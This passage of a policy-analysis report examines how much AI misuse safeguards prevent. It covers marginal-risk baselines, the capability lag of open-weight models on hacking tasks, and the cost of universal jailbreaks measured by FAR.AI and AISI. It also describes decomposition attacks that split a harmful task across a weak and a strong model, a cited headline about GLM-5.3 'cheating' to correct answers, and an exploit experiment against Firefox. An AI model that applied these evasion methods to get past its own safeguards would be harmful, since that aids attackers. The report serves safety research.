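If attackers can use two models together, safeguards may prevent fewer or more attacks than a calculation based on one model suggests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, study an attacker who has a weak unguarded model and access to a strong guarded one. The weak model breaks a harmful task into questions that look innocent, the strong model answers them, and the weak model assembles the answers. If this combination cut the job to 80 hours in the example with the older rival, the safeguards would prevent 166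 attacks instead of 233. But a laboratory that removed its safeguards might create a more dangerous combination. If the job took only 40 hours with two equal unguarded models used together, releasing the second would add about 81 attacks to the 368 that the first already allowed.

This reasoning does not apply to harms that users encounter by accident. A person in distress who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot did not seek out the least guarded one. As Williams and colleagues note, such harms probably grow with the number of people exposed, so one company's safeguards remain useful to its own users whatever a rival does.

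### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The risk a safeguard prevents is the marginal risk of removing it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the idea of judging models by marginal risk prominent in the debate over open weights with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask anyone who warns of a misuse to name the threat, describe the risk and the defences that existed before open models, give evidence of what open models add, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. They applied this list to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and rival models.

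The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the example, releasing the same unguarded frontier model to the same attackers adds 350 attacks compared with a world without AI, 233 if the older model is already out, and none if an equal one is. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers' policies were inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI models. They warn that including them can make each new model look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

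Suppose developers release fifteen unguarded models one after another, each shortening the novices' job by 10 hours, from 200 down to 50. The first adds about four successful attacks a year, the last adds 67, and all fifteen together add 350. Yet each raises the total by the same 22%, so a developer that looked only at percentages would not notice that each model adds more attacks than the one before. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms for a similar reason, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

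A company can also use a rival's lack of safeguards to excuse its own. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models through their own services, and neither has safeguards. If only one company adds them, it prevents no attacks, because attackers use the other service, but if both do, they prevent 318. Each can therefore truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero. Williams and colleagues report that by October 2025 at least six AI companies had safety policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. They fear that this lets the least responsible company set the standard. They compare the situation to that of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. No mine owner could have prevented the illness alone, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

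An estimate that a safeguard prevents zero harm is much harder to avoid when the alternative is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A developer that has not yet published its weights can still decide whether to do so.

### How long the benefit lasts

The example compares fixed situations, but substitutes for a restricted model become available over time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this formally. A sophisticated attacker who cannot get a restricted model may steal it, buy access through an intermediary, develop something similar or wait for a foreign release, and uses whichever route works first. If each route has a constant chance per year of succeeding, the expected wait is one divided by the sum of those chances. Defenders without access also have to wait, so restricting a model can give attackers an advantage when they find substitutes faster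 than defenders do.

This is a serious problem for safeguards that restrict access. In the extreme case, where a hostile state already has an equally good model, restricting access doesn't change what the state can do and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that restriction is then justified only if the misuse by others it prevents, plus any lasting harm from an irreversible release, outweighs what defenders lose.

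In Commey's model, safeguards can be worthwhile against weaker attackers even on open weights. Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove the safeguards but that some opportunistic users will still be deterred. The safeguards are worth having if the harm they prevent outweighs the trouble they cause defenders and the other benefits lost. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the defensive benefit by 13%, but both figures are illustrative assumptions.

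When a developer gives selected defenders early access, the head start helps only if they finish installing their protection before the public release and before attackers get a substitute model. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of working. Postponing the public release forever would barely improve the odds, because attackers get their substitute elsewhere.

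### Adding outside defences

Clymer and colleagues also describe how outside defences fit into their equations. Better email filters or faster patching lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Vaccines and backups may lower the damage *D* from a successful attack. None of these defences affects how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards.

If an outside defence halves the chance of success on every route, it halves *U*, *V*, *N* and *G*, and so halves the difference the safeguards make. In the example with the older rival, the outside defence alone cuts successful attacks from 368 to 184. Adding the safeguards cuts them to 68, so the safeguards prevent about 116 attacks, compared with 233 without the outside defence. They still prevent 63% of the attacks that the outside defence would have let through.

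The safeguards also reduce the number of attacks the outside defence prevents, from 184 to 68. If the outside defence stopped 99% of attacks, the safeguards would prevent only about two more a year. That might be too few to justify the cost of the safeguards if each attack were a small fraud, but more than enough if each caused an epidemic.

### What nobody has measured

Developers can test how long it takes to get past a safeguard and, with more difficulty, how much faster people work with a model's help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want studies that measure this speedup in human participants, with conventional tools as the baseline, to become standard practice. Other inputs rely on judgement, because nobody has measured how many people would attempt a given large-scale attack, how long they would persist, how many know of a suitable unguarded model, or how much time they would lose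 by switching to it. Too few catastrophic attacks have succeeded to estimate *D* or the success curves for them.

A similar exercise in cybersecurity shows how much experts disagree about these numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks risk down into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change each number in one scenario, let them discuss their disagreements, and asked again. The experts differed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact results, and Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

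The most troublesome unknown in judging safeguards is how long attackers will keep trying. Adding 50 hours to an attack prevents 63% of attacks if attackers give up after an average of 50 hours, 22% if the average is 200, and 5% if it is 1,000. A developer cannot learn which of these figures to use by testing the safeguard better.

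## Tests of what attackers can do with unguarded models

How much a safeguard prevents depends heavily on the best unguarded model attackers can get instead. That model's abilities are much easier to measure than attackers' patience, and several groups have measured them in cybersecurity, usually expressing the result as a capability lag.

### The lag in cyber tasks

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and looked for closed models that had done about as well.

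One set of tests consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen needed only a technical background and a little knowledge of security, while eight were meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's model matched one released five months before it.

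The other set used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. A range called The Last Ones has about 20 computers and 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking ability for the next step or couldn't stay on track through a long task.

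From these tests together, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But AISI warns that GLM-5.2's results do not show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a slightly longer lag of six to seven months in October, using a newer model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on the Cyber ECI, an index Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The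 Epoch Brief*. Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests.

The two estimates differ largely because they use different end dates. AISI counted the months from the closed model's release to the open model's release. Epoch counted from the closed model's release to October, almost two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3's lag would be between four and six months, about the same as GLM-5.2's.

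The lag at release is the time defenders had to prepare before attackers could download the ability. The current lag is how far behind an attacker is with today's best open-weight model, and it grows every day until a better one comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. These figures are for general ability, not hacking, and they count only closed models that the public could use. Including models that laboratories had kept private could make the lag longer.

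The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber tasks. Epoch found a larger lag in cyber tasks than in general, where the lag had averaged four months since January. It is therefore unclear whether open-weight models are unusually weak or unusually strong at hacking.

A third approach is to measure how long a job a model can do, in terms of the time a human expert would need. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lyptus Research did this with 291 hacking tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. In the same study, the length of job the best models could do had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could do jobs about half as long as closed models could.

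That difference is smaller than the effect of the tester's budget. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex produce ten million tokens (word fragments) instead of two million, the length of job it could do rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An attacker with an older model may therefore achieve more than one with a newer model if they have more money to spend. Open-weight models also cost less to run. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

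### How good GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are at attacking

A lag in months is a poor measure of what an attacker could do. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 included ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives the flawed software and its fix, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI reports the share of available points that each model earned. For this test, CAISI switched off the closed models' classifiers so that the scores would reflect the models' ability and not their tendency to refuse.

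Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out after CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2. CAISI and its British counterpart later tested Kimi K3. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 32% | CAISI |
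| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected organisations only | 57% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed, vetted organisations only | 78% | Z.ai |

CAISI rewrote the benchmark's software for its own use, so its scores and Z.ai's are not strictly comparable. Even so, GLM-5.3 seems to have improved greatly on GLM-5.2 in two months, although both have the same base model. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, and did so by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. That may be why it beats GPT-5.5 on this benchmark but scores slightly below it on Epoch's broader index.

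GLM-5.3 also comes close to Mythos Preview here, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its own exploit tests, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. GLM-5.3 is still five points behind on Epoch's index, so the lag is slightly longer than the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

The newer closed model, Mythos 5, has a clearer lead, especially when given more time. In a timed test by Z.ai, it completed 181 attack-building tasks in two hours and 247 in six, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 and 130.

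The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario required several dependent steps through a simulated network. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and the company had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

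Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which it could compare with the altered version. A real attacker would benefit from the same memory when attacking open-source software, but not when attacking a company's private programs, so a high score on such a test may overstate the danger to the company.

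### How readily the GLM models help

The GLM models have refusal training. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests that stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. Publicly known jailbreaks did not help much and often made the answers less detailed. But when CAISI had the model build attacks as an agent in ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused. Those tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and a real attacker would not have to state one either.

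The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result. In its tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or harm, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The most quoted figures on GLM-5.3 come from Anthropic. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases malicious actors' ability to hack, but acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

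Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and customers who worry about the safety of a cheaper open-weight model may prefer to pay for Claude. The finding also makes Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview look wise. But the claim that GLM-5.3 readily helps with attacks is well supported, because other testers had no more trouble getting help from it than Anthropic did. It refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and Epoch met no refusals in a much longer experiment. The comparison with Claude depends more on Anthropic's word and needs checking against outside tests of closed models.

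The exact percentage hardly matters for someone who has the weights, because they can remove the refusals. It matters more for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company and cannot alter it, a group that probably includes most of the novices.

### The Firefox experiment

Epoch's experiment tested whether an attacker with a modest budget could use GLM-5.3 against Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. When Mozilla, its developer, fixes a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before the updated browser reaches users. During this delay, called the patch gap, an attacker can learn about the flaw from the fix while users are still exposed. This used to take considerable time and expertise, so few attackers could do it.

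In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how Epoch's team tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, the team gave GLM-5.3 only the information available on the day that version was released. The model had up to 48 hours to produce a working attack. To succeed, it had to make a web page that took a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor would only have to open the page, without clicking or downloading anything. An attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords.

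GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. For the most recent versions, the attacks also relied on a second flaw that had not been made public. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 version. The fix should make later attacks of this kind harder.

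The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the team's spending on the Firefox research, which totaled over $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of six versions. That total includes preliminary tests and building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. A criminal might not need everything the researchers paid for, since some of it served to make the experiment fair, but might also waste money on mistakes that Epoch's researchers knew how to avoid. The $1,000 figure is a better estimate of what a second attacker would pay after getting a working setup from the first.

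The team also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked. The failures do show that an attacker with GLM-5.3 and that budget could fail against a well-defended target.

The researchers used GLM-5.3 through several companies' services, including Z.ai's own. None of the services refused or intervened. The team had described the work as a security exercise, but says it otherwise behaved just as a real attacker would. This is a bad result for monitoring hosted open-weight models, because each company could have seen days of attempts to break into a browser.

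One weakness of the experiment is that professional AI researchers wrote the instructions and built the environment, so the imaginary hacker was unsophisticated only in budget and information. A better test of what amateurs could do would give them the same model and the same $1,000.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the moving frontier

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five days after Epoch published the Firefox results. Ament and colleagues had already noted that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, based on early benchmark figures from Moonshot. It is the best open-weight model in general ability as of December 3, according to Raschka's figures. If its hacking ability is in line with its general ability, the October estimates of the cyber lag, which used GLM-5.3, are already a little too long.

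In Raschka's comparison, the lag has moved up and down between about two and six months, so one strong release does not establish a trend. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and K3.1 Pro was 64, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind.

Closed models have also improved. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the range that GLM-5.2 later failed to complete. AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

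Even if open-weight models stay four months behind closed ones, the value of safeguards varies with how much closed models improve in that time. An attacker using an open-weight model loses little if the improvement is small. But if closed models become able to break into well-protected networks during those months, their safeguards temporarily restrict a capability that no open-weight model offers.

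### Altered copies and further training

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed. The number is a poor measure of danger, because a small model that can barely write a working program counts as much as an altered copy of a leading model. But it shows that removing safeguards is a common hobby as well as a research technique.

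An attacker can also train a model to be better at causing harm. The published lags mostly don't account for this. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with their refusals removed.

In 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested what a well-equipped attacker could do with them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and on hacking puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss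 might have slightly increased what was possible in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

That reassurance applied to one model in August 2025. GLM-5.3 is much more capable, and Z.ai improved it through post-training, which suggests that further post-training aimed at attack could make it better at attacking. The method remains more useful than the result, because a developer can still train its own model for harm before deciding whether to publish the weights.

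### Novices and biology

Much less is known about how much an unguarded model helps a would-be bioterrorist. A program can check whether an attack on a browser works, but safe tests in biology have to use harmless substitutes. Many of these tests measure only whether a model will answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct.

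The most informative evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to use either AI models or only the internet. Randomisation makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one such trial, run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, attempted a series of tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material.

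Four of the people with AI models finished (5.2%), as did five of those with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

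Trials of written and computer-based work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered difficult questions relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered. In a 2025 trial reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it.

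The difference in results between the two kinds of trial is plausible. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but it cannot do the lab work, and a beginner may not notice a mistake they need to ask about. An unguarded model may therefore improve someone's written plan much more than their chance of succeeding.

So few people finished the whole job in the laboratory trial that it could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion. Its estimate of 1.4 is therefore rough, and it applies to models from mid-2025, which attackers would no longer choose. Later models are better at biology and at interpreting photographs of an experiment, so a repeat of the trial today might find more uplift.

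### What "has it" leaves out

The tests suggest that an unguarded model is of little use to an attacker who lacks the other things an attack requires. The rule that defenders should assume every attacker has such a model doesn't account for whether attackers can make good use of it.

Hardware is the most obvious requirement. GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home computer, so an attacker has to rent data-centre chips or pay a hosting company for each request. Paying a hosting company is easier and cheaper, but the company might stop the attack. No company did so in the Firefox experiment, though one could start at any time. Attackers who want both privacy and a leading model have to run the model themselves.

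Skill still matters because somebody has to choose the target, give the model useful instructions and recognise when it has gone wrong. In the written biology trial, AI models working alone often did better than novices who were using them, which shows that the novices failed to get the best out of the models. Agents reduce this problem in hacking, where a model can test its own work for two days without help, but they reduce it much less in a laboratory.

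Setup was the largest expense in the Firefox experiment. It is also the easiest obstacle for one attacker to remove for others, because working instructions and tools can be copied for free. A criminal who buys them does not need to repeat Epoch's $100,000 of research, but one who cannot find them or does not trust the seller may have to.

Finally, attackers must know that a suitable model exists. Professionals almost certainly do. Nine days after GLM-5.2's public release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) told general readers that it rivalled leading American models as an agent at roughly half the running cost. But someone who has never heard of Z.ai and acts on an angry impulse will probably ask whichever chatbot is already on their phone, and the outcome will then depend on how well that chatbot's safeguards work.

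## Tests of how hard safeguards are to get past, and whom they hinder

The cost of getting past a chatbot's safeguards varies widely depending on which company made it. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, assessed that cost for four closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. These results also provide some of the outside evidence that Anthropic's comparison between Claude and the weakly guarded GLM-5.3 needed.

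### What FAR.AI's prices measure

FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks, which *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines as those that get usable answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field. The team wrote 72 requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. They assembled 1,000 random combinations of 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They first tried each combination on eight requests per field. Only those that worked on at least half advanced to a larger set, and only those that passed that stage were tested on all 72.

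| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost to one attacker, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

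The last column leaves out biology for Grok and Gemini, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak there for either.

The headline prices of $58 and $278 are the cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so the last column is a better guide. It estimates the cost for someone who tries combinations one at a time, drops the weak ones early and stops once one has proved reliable. On that estimate, jailbreaking Gemini costs slightly more than the advertised $300. An attacker who skipped the early screening would pay between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini, and under $1,000 for Grok. The ranking of the models is the same on all these estimates.

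The $14,200 figure is a lower bound. If *n* attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably no higher than about 3/*n*. After 1,500 failures, for instance, we can be fairly confident that at most one such combination in 500 works, and the bound is roughly the cost of trying 500. It is the same for every model and field in which the search found nothing that worked, so it depends mainly on how extensively FAR.AI searched. Breaking Fable 5 by this method may cost $15,000 or $1 million, or it may be impossible.

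The bound also applies only to fixed attacks, because Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adjust to a model's responses. They consider those methods especially effective against well-guarded models but too expensive to run across the whole test. They sent every request as ordinary chat, so they didn't test what an agent would do over a long task. The prices for Grok and Gemini may overstate what a skilled attacker would pay, since 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones.

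Other omissions make the estimated cost too low. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They include the price of the queries but not the cost of replacing closed accounts, although an attacker who sends a service hundreds of requests about nerve agents may well lose a few. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were correct.

The automated graders found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. This would be the most reassuring result if it were solid, because a single success in biology could do so much damage. But the graders missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a sample that people also marked. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The sample was small, though, and the same graders found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older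 Grok 4.3, so reaching 75% was possible. The drop from ten to none suggests that the developer strengthened its biology safeguards while leaving those in other fields about as weak as before, or weaker.

FAR.AI's ranking is more than four months old. In August, F5 (2026), a company that sells network security, also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom in a different test. A later model, Grok 4.7 High, has since reached third place on F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, so Grok's safeguards may have improved a lot. OpenAI says, based on its own tests and those of outside testers it worked with, that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

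### The same safeguards against specialists

GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards did much worse against AISI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long agent tasks, such as finding flaws and building attacks, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

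AISI had help that a criminal would not have. OpenAI let AISI's testers read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, gave them the exact wording of its policies, and told them immediately how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. This help would make the safeguards quicker to get past, but how much quicker is unknown, because nobody has published a comparison of the same team working with and without it.

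Tests of the earlier GPT-5.5 showed the same contrast. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, while AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, as The Decoder reported. A model that passes FAR.AI's test can therefore still be jailbroken by specialists within hours.

Six hours is still a long time by past standards. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain kinds of request. The UK government describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours, and adds that the safeguards on every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way.

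OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of its own safeguards. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak it found let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, almost the same as without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI made further changes it solved none. The last result covers only the jailbreak that OpenAI had just fixed. The 10.0% is more informative because it shows the safeguards stopping most of an attack they had not yet been adjusted to stop.

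These results fit the division between marginal actors and patient ones. The hypothetical novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has less than $30,000 to spend, so a search costing $14,200 would use up about half the budget before the attack began. A ransomware gang could pay for the search with one modest ransom, and the sum would be trivial for a state. Both would worry more about the days of suspicious requests that the developer could read afterwards.

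### Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5 and depends on its safeguards to withhold the most dangerous hacking abilities. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers. When they detect a request about hacking, or about most of biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers are also meant to detect attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

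Before the launch on June 9, outside researchers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and the model complied with none of them. AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first test. This suggests that hours of testing are a poor measure of safeguards, because a developer may learn more from a few hours of a specialist team's work than from months of other people's.

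According to Anthropic, Fable 5 with its classifiers on performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. In June, the safeguards therefore removed Fable 5's whole advantage over Opus 4.8. By the end of August, attackers had a better fallback in GLM-5.3, which clearly beat Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench. Even allowing for the different testers, someone whom Fable 5 turns away would now do better to use GLM-5.3 than to accept an answer from Opus 4.8. The safeguards now withhold only the difference in ability between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5.

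People disagree about what counts as breaking such a system. A hacker claimed a jailbreak within days of the launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company did not accept it as one. In a second report, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. The US government learned of this and responded on June 12 by placing export controls on both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

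Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique had not exposed any special capability, because every other model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. If the company's account is right, the extra interruptions brought users almost no extra safety, since an attacker could have had the same help from another model.

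To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic and several partners have drafted a 0-to-4 scale for jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. If the first score is zero, the finding counts as only informational. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before any tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

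This scale effectively measures marginal risk and has the same weakness, since each stronger open-weight release lowers the scores of jailbreaks in closed models. It is reasonable for deciding which report to deal with first, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the overall danger was growing.

Anthropic has also opened a programme for reporting ways past Fable 5's cyber safeguards on HackerOne, a site where companies invite outsiders to report security problems. Each report lets the company fix a weakness before more people exploit it.

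### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

The most promising safeguard for a model that people will download is to leave dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how long this protection lasts. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering out text about biological threats for some of them, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

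Protections that developers add after the main training have seldom survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times better than earlier methods. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

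Three hundred million tokens is about 2,000 books' worth of text. An organised group could afford the computing for a model of this size, but it would also have to collect the text. A novice who only followed a short guide to removing refusals would gain little.

The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, because the filtered models could then use it. This is a serious limitation for agents, which routinely search the web, though the attacker benefits only from material the agent can find. Filtering is therefore better at hiding knowledge that is scattered or hard to recognise than knowledge contained in one public document.

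It was also unclear whether a result from such small models would hold for large ones, which can infer more from the data left after filtering. GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives some reason to think it would. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models, filtering set back learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have, and the effect grew with model size. Their models were still far smaller than frontier models.

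None of this does much to prevent hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. Filtering could make a future open-weight model less useful to a bioterrorist while leaving it just as useful to a ransomware gang.

### What defenders lose

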